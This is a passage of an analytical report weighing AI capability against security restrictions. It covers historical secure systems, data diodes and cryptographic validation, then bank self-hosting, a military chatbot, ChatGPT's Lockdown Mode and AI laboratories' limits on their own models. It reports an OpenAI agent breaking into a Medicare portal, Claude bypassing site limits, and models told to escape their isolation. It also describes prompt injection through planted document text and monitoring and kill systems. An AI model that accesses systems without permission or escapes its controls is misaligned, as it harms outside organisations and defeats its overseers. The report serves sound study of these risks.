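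The field tests went well, and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. It ran on hardware that was by then slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for many people sharing one computer, while customers were moving to individual workstations. Export controls would have made it hard to sell abroad, even to close allies.

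Lipner attributes the cancellation to too small a market. He managed the group at Digital and made the decision, so he isn't a neutral witness. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. But sales of the first A1 system, Honeywell's SCOMP, support his view. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 and never broke even on it. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3.

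Demand was weak partly because government buyers wrote strong security requirements into requests for proposals and then waived or weakened them. Low sales kept prices high, which discouraged more buyers. Banks mostly worried about people altering data without permission, while the Orange Book concentrated on keeping data secret. A company whose main fear is a changed bank account number could repeat this mismatch today by buying an agent that protects well against leaks but not against unauthorized changes.

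The restrictions also made ordinary work difficult. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which a military email system that followed the standard model of mandatory controls was almost unusable. Developers could make such systems practical by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical argument for security. Designers of restricted agents face the same problem when they let an agent or its user endorse untrusted data.

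If only a few customers buy the secure version of a system, other software companies have little reason to support it. Honeywell avoided this drawback of restrictions with an earlier system, Multics. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recalls that Honeywell shipped the security controls to all its customers, so applications had to work with them.

The government did get vendors to meet a lower standard, C2. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, and it became hard for an agency to buy one that hadn't passed. Buyers gave up very little, because the C2 system was the vendor's ordinary product. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the C2 security features anyway.

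Evaluation wasn't a reliable sign of security. An international scheme replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s, and researchers who looked for flaws soon found that evaluated products withstood attack no better than unevaluated ones. In 2014, the US part of that scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it diverted researchers and vendors into mandatory controls and paperwork that customers didn't value.

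This history suggests that formal guarantees may not be enough to sell restricted agents, but those agents differ from the earlier systems in two ways. A customer had to accept the VAX kernel for everything that ran on the machine, whereas a company can restrict the agent that makes payments without restricting its research assistant. Software can also now handle much of the work of following the rules. People in the email experiment had to manage the labels themselves, whereas an agent like Prudentia tracks them automatically.

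### One-way links at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to protect the computers that perform safety, security and emergency functions from attacks that would alter data or software, block access to systems, or disrupt equipment. The agency's guide describes one way to meet this requirement that its staff consider acceptable.

Operators rely heavily on separation. According to Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, critical safety and security systems have no direct access to the web. But engineers and managers on the business network still want to see temperatures, pressures and alarms from the plant. A one-way hardware link, often called a data diode, can supply these without letting anything back in. A typical link works like this:

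1. Software on the plant side collects the readings and acknowledges them, since most network equipment expects a reply to what it sends.
2. A transmitter turns the readings into pulses of light and sends them down an optical fibre.
3. A detector on the business side turns the light back into data. This side has no transmitter and the plant side has no detector, so no signal can travel the other way.
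4. Software on the business side builds a copy of the plant's data, which staff can search as they like.

The plant can't find out whether a reading arrived, so the software usually sends extra data that the receiver can use to repair gaps.

A firewall also blocks incoming traffic, but it relies on software and settings, so an attacker may exploit a flaw or an administrator's mistake. A one-way link would still block incoming commands even if an attacker controlled every computer on the business network. Waterfall Security, which sells these links, recommends replacing at least one layer of a nuclear plant's firewalls with them.

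The operator gives up everything that needs a signal to travel inward. An engineer at head office can see that a pump is overheating but can't switch it off. The pump's manufacturer can't log in to diagnose the fault, and nobody can install a software update over the link. Staff have to do these jobs on site. The link guarantees only that an attack can't come through it. OPSWAT's *PMMD (Portable Media and Mobile Device) Protection in the Nuclear Industry* points out that isolated plants depend on removable media such as USB sticks, which can carry malicious software. The problem is real, although OPSWAT sells protection against it.

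These losses are tolerable because a nuclear plant already has operators on site around the clock. Remote control would be convenient, but the plant can generate electricity without it.

The industry's main complaint has been about how much equipment the rule covers. In 2010, the NRC decided that the rule also applied to some systems outside the reactor's safety equipment if they related to radiological health and safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned in 2014 to narrow the rule to preventing radiological sabotage, arguing that the rule diverted resources from the equipment that mattered most. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced a revised guide that refers to industry guidance on identifying which equipment needs protection. Throughout this dispute, the institute called isolation the "first line of defense". The operators objected to strict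 controls where they thought the controls protected little, which is also a common objection to blanket restrictions on agents.

A company could use the same design for an AI agent that monitors equipment. If the agent is on the business side of a one-way link, an attacker who hijacks it can falsify its reports but can't send a command to the plant. A false report could still lead an operator to turn the wrong valve, so the plant needs its own instruments for anything important.

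The comparison is much weaker for the finance assistant, which has to both read strangers' invoices and make payments. A link that let email in and nothing out would still deliver a planted instruction. It would stop the assistant from leaking records, but also from paying suppliers, which is what the company bought it to do.

### Validated cryptography and the wait for certificates

US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard. A module is the software or hardware that performs the encryption, and many products contain one made by another company. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a joint programme run by Canada and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the results. In 2020, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* warned agencies that NIST regarded unvalidated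 cryptography as giving no protection, as if the data were plain text.

Agencies get evidence that a particular version of a module passed a defined set of tests, but they give up the freedom to switch to a newer version as soon as it comes out. If a developer fixes a flaw or adds a feature, the old certificate doesn't automatically cover the changed code, so an agency may have to choose between a certified older version and a better uncertified one.

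Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives a recent example. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, but its validated module wasn't certified until November 2026, about 19 months later. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products still have to package and test the validated version before agencies can use it. By December, only 23 of the 854 validation records Hurst had collected covered either of the two main new algorithms. Hurst points out that a regulated organisation can face a deadline to adopt these algorithms before it can buy an approved product containing them.

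Validation used to be faster. eSecurity Planet's *The U.S. Is Falling Behind on Encryption Standards* says it usually took six to twelve months under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. It links the slowdown to the more demanding FIPS 140-3, but that can't be the whole explanation. NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" in September 2020, days before it began accepting submissions under the new version.

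Lawlor (2025), in a talk for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in the government's part of the process and estimated that about 15 people were working on them. The programme had issued seven validations in August and September. At that pace, validating all 236 would have taken more than five years, though two months is a short period to judge by.

According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Intel module waited 250 days for its review to begin, and the review and corrections took another 91. A Fortinet product waited 183 days, and sec-certs still listed it as unfinished after 348 days in total. These figures don't include the laboratory testing that comes first. Both modules spent more than half their time on the list waiting for a reviewer, though they are only two examples.

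The government has tried several kinds of relief:

- **Interim certificates.** By the time NIST announced this option in 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new version, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. Interim certificates lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* explains that they gave less assurance because the review was less rigorous. The programme stopped taking submissions for them in December 2024.
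- **Lighter reviews.** In October 2025, the programme planned to concentrate its reviews on certain modules, cut the queue to six months by the end of the year, and eliminate it by mid-2026. The Intel module missed the first target, since its review began only in February 2026.
- **Automation.** Celi, Calis and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, call the process "heavily manual" and out of step with the industry. Their project has built software that checks submissions for errors immediately, so that a reviewer doesn't have to find them months later.

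Two testing laboratories disagree about whether the interim certificates helped. atsec described the queue as "much improved" when the option closed, but Lawlor reported a year later that the measures hadn't shortened the wait much. Either way, the government shortened the process partly by accepting less assurance than the process was meant to provide.

Agencies kept buying validated modules despite the delays. In November 2026, two months after the last FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list, NIST counted more than 1,000 active modules. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) examines how that change affects procurement. Most users never notice which version of a module encrypts their files, so for years using an older one made little difference to them. The delay mattered much more when agencies needed the new algorithms themselves.

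An AI agent is harder to certify than a cryptographic module. For a given key and message, a standard encryption algorithm must produce a specific result, which a laboratory can check against a known answer. Not every email an agent might read has a known correct response, so a certificate could show only that the model passed certain tests.

Long waits would also be more harmful for AI models. Claude Opus 5 resisted browser attacks far better than Opus 4.8, which was only about two months older. An agency that waited 19 months for a certified model could get one that was less capable and easier to hijack than the current version.

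It would make more sense to certify the part that doesn't need to change. A payment gate that rejects unapproved account numbers can stay the same when the company replaces the model behind it. A laboratory can test the gate by sending it forbidden payments and checking that it rejects every one. Such a gate is close to the 1972 panel's idea of a component small enough to analyse completely.

### When buyers paid for assurance

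The Orange Book appears twice in this comparison because its lower and higher classes had such different results.

| Product | Did a rule require it? | Was the lost function central to the job? | How could an outsider check the guarantee? | Was the ordinary product improving quickly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at B2 and above | No general requirement | Often | Long expert evaluation | Yes | Few sales |
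| C2 computers | Yes, for national security information | No | Expert evaluation | Yes | Became the normal purchase |
| One-way links | Protection required, with some choice of method | No | Inspecting the hardware | Not in ways the plant needed | Still in use |
| Validated cryptography | Yes, for federal agencies | Usually not | Laboratory tests and government review | Slowly, until the new algorithms | Still in use, with long delays |

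All three of the products that lasted had a rule supporting their use, partly because these are regulated industries. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what unregulated companies would buy voluntarily. But the contrast between the Orange Book's classes is informative, because the same government ran both evaluations in the same period. Agencies bought C2 systems when required to, but mostly passed over the stricter systems when those were optional.

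That contrast alone doesn't show how much the rule mattered, since C2 was also much cheaper for vendors and easier for users. Cryptography helps separate the two explanations. Validation caused long and expensive delays, yet agencies kept buying validated modules because they had no permitted alternative. A rule can therefore sustain demand for an expensive guarantee, but it can also reduce the pressure to speed up a slow process, because customers can't buy something else.

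Where buyers had more choice, their decisions seem to have depended mostly on which function they would lose. A nuclear plant can work without remote control, but by 1990 an office computer was of little use without a network connection. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers. By the time companies could build machines to the highest class, customers needed networked computers, which the criteria hadn't been written for. A restricted agent has a similar problem if it handles fixed tasks well but the company mostly needs it to act on instructions in incoming email.

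Independent checking helped only when the check was quick and tested the right thing. An inspector can look at a one-way link and confirm that the plant side has no receiver. By contrast, a secure network system called Blacker needed five years of evaluation before it earned its A1 rating in 1991, and ordinary products could overtake it in that time. Similarly, it is much easier to confirm that a restricted agent lacks credentials than that its software tracks labels correctly, which an expert may have to check again after each change.

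The speed of improvement is the least favourable condition for AI agents. Digital tied its guarantee to one generation of hardware and lost customers as newer machines overtook it. A deployer can partly avoid this problem by putting the restriction outside the model, as with the payment gate. Doing so doesn't help when the restriction rules out the task, as CaMeL's fixed plans did on AgentDyn.

The strictest computers may have been worth buying even though demand for them was weak. If a military office leaked secrets, much of the harm fell on other people, while the office had to pay for the secure machine and put up with its limits. A manager could apply the break-even rule correctly to the office's own gains and losses and still choose too little security for the country. The same can happen when a company deploys an agent that handles its customers' records, unless the law or a contract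 makes the company bear the customers' losses.

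## What banks, governments, vendors and AI laboratories have chosen

Since 2024, banks, armed forces and AI laboratories have chosen between more capable AI and tighter security. Some keep their data on their own machines, some cut off network access, and others have moved to a more capable system with fewer limits. They usually explain what they gained much more fully than what they gave up.

### Banks that run models on their own systems

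In December 2025, HSBC announced a multi-year agreement to run models from the French developer Mistral AI on the bank's own systems. The models will improve an internal platform that helps staff write to clients, analyse long lending documents and translate. HSBC said it made the agreement for productivity and Mistral's expertise. It did not mention giving up any capability or cite a rule requiring self-hosting. Mistral's chief executive, who had a commercial interest in the deal, promised "full ownership of data".

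HSBC's agreement with Mistral avoids one disadvantage of self-hosting. A clinic that hosts its own model has to choose from those anyone can download, and the best of these are months behind the best hosted models. A large bank can negotiate a licence instead. HSBC's covers Mistral's current and future commercial models, so the bank can upgrade when Mistral releases a better one. But for the work it gives to Mistral, HSBC is still limited to Mistral's best model.

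BNP Paribas (2026) explained its reasoning more fully when it renewed its agreement with Mistral in May for three years. The bank is developing AI on its own premises for processes such as know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and whether they might be laundering money. It said it is doing this because such processes have high requirements for data sensitivity, security and compliance. Across the group, it uses models from several suppliers and chooses among them based on performance, data sensitivity and geography.

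This is close to the rule of splitting work by task. The bank accepts a narrower choice of models where a leak would do the most damage and can use a stronger model elsewhere. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy the checks lose, if any.

Regulation explains only part of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to manage the risk of depending on outside technology suppliers and to plan how to leave the important ones, but it doesn't forbid hosted models. BNP Paribas also chose its approach before the act applied. Its first contract with Mistral, in 2024, brought the models into the bank's internal infrastructure, and the bank's announcement that year presented controlled on-premises deployment as a good fit for highly regulated institutions.

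Self-hosting does not defend against prompt injection, and neither bank presented it as a defence. Customers supply many of the documents in a know-your-customer file, so a dishonest customer could plant an instruction in one of them. The bank's other decision, to keep "full expert validation of risks and decisions", limits the damage. This safeguard adds little work because an expert has to judge the customer anyway, but it is imperfect because the expert may rely on a summary that the planted text has altered.

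BNP Paribas also has an assistant that talks directly to customers of its online bank, Hello bank!, and more than a million clients have had access since January 2026. The bank says its generative AI interprets requests and routes them, and that human advisers are available. If the model does nothing else, it resembles the action selector, the strictest of the restricted designs, and an attacker who hijacked it could do little more than send customers to the wrong department.

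### The Air Force's in-house chatbot and its replacement

The US Air Force launched NIPRGPT, a limited chatbot on the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, in June 2024 and gave it up 18 months later. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, the laboratory's chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called it a "critical bridge" while larger commercial tools went through the military's security checks. She expected more powerful tools to follow, so the Air Force knew it was accepting a weaker tool temporarily.

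Air Force leaders also wanted to give troops an approved tool so that they wouldn't put sensitive data into unauthorised ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. People who favour the strongest model warn that restrictions drive staff to less safe products, but the Air Force treated that risk as a reason to offer a restricted product quickly. More than 80,000 people tried it within three months, and 700,000 across the Pentagon eventually used it. Those numbers show that people wanted an approved tool, but they don't measure whether people stopped using unauthorised ones.

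According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), the chatbot had no access to any system or network outside its authorised boundaries. Users could enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, but not classified material, export-controlled data, health records or any information that identified a person. A personnel officer therefore couldn't use it to summarise a complaint that named anyone, even though the tool ran inside a military network and a certified military team had tried to break into it.

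Despite those precautions, the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance concerns. Some AI companies objected that the Air Force was wasting time and money on something they already sold.

Even when an organisation hosts its own AI system, the users depend on whoever pays for it. On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial models that started with Google's Gemini. The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT during 2026 but brought the date forward to 31 December 2025, when the contract ended. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users had three weeks to move, with no export tool or automatic file transfer. In a memo to staff, the department acknowledged that the new platform "may not meet every specific need".

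The Pentagon has since added more models. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon cleared a version of xAI's model for controlled unclassified information, as it had Gemini. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that it also added OpenAI's model. This is the clearest public case of a deployer moving from a restricted system to more capable ones.

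However, the Pentagon's replacement of NIPRGPT is weaker evidence about this trade than it seems. NIPRGPT reportedly ran customised versions of Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so its models may not have been much worse than the one that replaced it, and some users may have lost the model they preferred. The bigger change was in security approval. NIPRGPT was meant as a stopgap until commercial products passed the Pentagon's security checks, and they had now done so. The Pentagon kept its approval requirement and switched to the stronger option once that option met it. Neither system was for classified data, so the move also doesn't show what the Pentagon would accept for classified work.

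### Lockdown Mode

Most deployers can't build their own platform, so they depend on the limits that vendors offer. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, for example, gives up features for a firmer limit. It is meant to stop the last stage of a data theft, in which planted text gets the assistant to send out private information. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the features the setting turns off.

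| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | A stored page can be out of date or contain planted text |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Users can upload and generate images |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Ordinary conversation |
| Code written in Canvas, a shared workspace | No network access | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps whatever network access it has |
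| Files | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Users can upload files, which may contain planted text |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | Blocks live access and changes that conflict with its protections | Some apps may still work |
| Connected apps, managed workplaces | Administrators decide | Data can leak through any app they allow |

Several of these limits match attacks that have already worked. Blocking web images, for instance, stops answers from leaking data through image addresses.

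When OpenAI launched the setting in February 2026, it wrote that the setting "deterministically disables" certain tools, but it warns on the help page that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". Both statements can be true. The setting structurally guarantees that no live request leaves OpenAI's controlled network through ChatGPT's browsing, but whether data can leave at all depends on which apps the administrator has connected.

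OpenAI therefore advises administrators not to allow changes through any app, even a trusted one, unless they know an attacker couldn't see the result. The finance assistant would fail that test as soon as it emailed a supplier. Lockdown Mode suits an executive who wants to ask questions about confidential documents, but a company can't use it to secure an agent whose job is to write to strangers. It also doesn't protect against false answers, such as a wrong amount taken from an uploaded invoice.

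OpenAI first offered the setting on its plans for large companies, education and healthcare, for a small set of people who face advanced threats. In June 2026 it extended the setting to personal and small-business accounts, and described it as also suitable when a user is willing to give up some functions for stricter limits. On personal accounts, people can turn it off for a single chat, so they don't have to give up live browsing everywhere to protect one conversation. This also makes the protection easier to lose, because people are most tempted to turn it off when it blocks a feature they need. An employer can avoid this by assigning staff a role that only the workspace's owner can change.

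*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* (Jungco, 2026) covers the wider release. The millions in the headline are people who may turn the setting on. Without a count of how many have, we can't tell whether people who understand the trade-off usually accept it.

OpenAI lets developers give its coding agent, Codex, internet access, restrict that access to a list of approved sites, and limit the kinds of request Codex may send. The settings page labels internet access an elevated risk, and OpenAI plans to remove such labels as its safeguards improve. Anthropic has gone further towards autonomy by making auto mode the default in its coding agent. Both companies sell these agents to people who want long tasks done without interruption, so each restriction takes away some of what customers are paying for.

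### The Medicare breach

An unrestricted agent can harm an organisation that never deployed one. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody believed at that stage that personal information had been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

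OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs and had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but it did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody read it for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

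The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. Services Australia worked on securing the portal. Stricter rules for the agency's own AI agents wouldn't have prevented the breach, because OpenAI chose the permissions of the agent involved. Australia bore the consequences, and a law could make the company pay for such harm.

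A structural limit on OpenAI's side would have worked, because an agent that reads only stored copies of web pages can't send commands to a government server. But the agent also couldn't look up a figure missing from those copies, which could be a real loss for research on medical spending.

### The laboratories' limits on their own models

OpenAI has since accepted a similar loss and now gives its most advanced models a stored version of the web during training instead of live internet access. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Both decisions came after the companies' own models reached or acted on outside systems without permission.

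OpenAI explained the trade-off more fully than either bank did. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that a live internet connection is useful for teaching models to browse, but also gives a capable and misaligned agent (one whose aims differ from its developer's) a way to affect systems beyond the company's control. OpenAI attributed the restriction to current limits in alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, and said it would stay until safeguards improved enough to justify wider access.

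OpenAI also adopted a standard that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This calls for a structural guarantee against a model that tries to get out on its own, whereas most of the designs in earlier sections assume an honest agent misled by text from an outsider.

*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI told its strongest models to escape their isolation. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens and found real vulnerabilities, some in widely used open-source software that OpenAI then helped to repair. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, every 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million. Few deployers could afford to test their own isolation this way, though they can benefit from the repairs.

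Complete isolation also wasn't feasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past the boundary, but acknowledges that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a central system added to limit the damage if that happens, which can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has put more published effort into isolating its models than any other laboratory, and it still combines isolation with probabilistic defences.

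Anthropic gave up live access even though it judged, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than incidents it had reported earlier. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic had briefed the White House, so it probably considered more than the harm to outsiders.

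Evaluations without the live web may miss problems. Anthropic discovered some of this behaviour because its tests used real websites, and a model may behave differently on an imitation. Customers could then be the first to see a problem that more realistic tests would have caught. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar choice after its agents acted on outside systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

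None of these decisions took the live web away from customers. ChatGPT still browses it unless someone turns on Lockdown Mode. There are decent reasons to treat internal models and products differently. An internal model may lack the safeguards of a released one, as the agent in the Medicare breach did, and a laboratory can do a lot of its training on stored pages, while customers often need live ones. But a simpler explanation also fits, which is that a laboratory finds it easier to restrict its own research than a product that has to compete with other companies' products.

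### Incidents, rules and costs

Incidents explain the laboratories' choices best. OpenAI could have trained on stored pages before 2026, and what it would lose by doing so was already known. The incidents gave it better information about how often its models would act outside their limits, which is a good reason to change a decision. They also brought bad publicity and, according to IANS, a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. A company might have made the same change at the same time whether it was responding to the new information or mainly worried about its reputation.

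The Air Force ran its own AI tools in 2024 because commercial ones lacked approval, and it switched within weeks once an approved platform became available. Agencies buying encryption similarly choose the best certified product. This suggests that approving strong models faster would change government purchases more than new evidence about the drawbacks of restrictions would.

BNP Paribas comes closest to weighing the drawbacks of a weaker system in advance, because it lists performance alongside data sensitivity and varies its choice by task. But the banks talk about time saved, and the Air Force counted users. To learn from these cases, a deployer would need to know how many tasks each system failed that a stronger one would have completed.

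The public record also leaves out many decisions. Banks issue press releases when they sign contracts for self-hosted models, but probably not when they connect a hosted agent to their email. Laboratories can report only the incidents they detect, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. Restriction may therefore look more common among deployers than it is, and failures of unrestricted agents may look rarer than they are.
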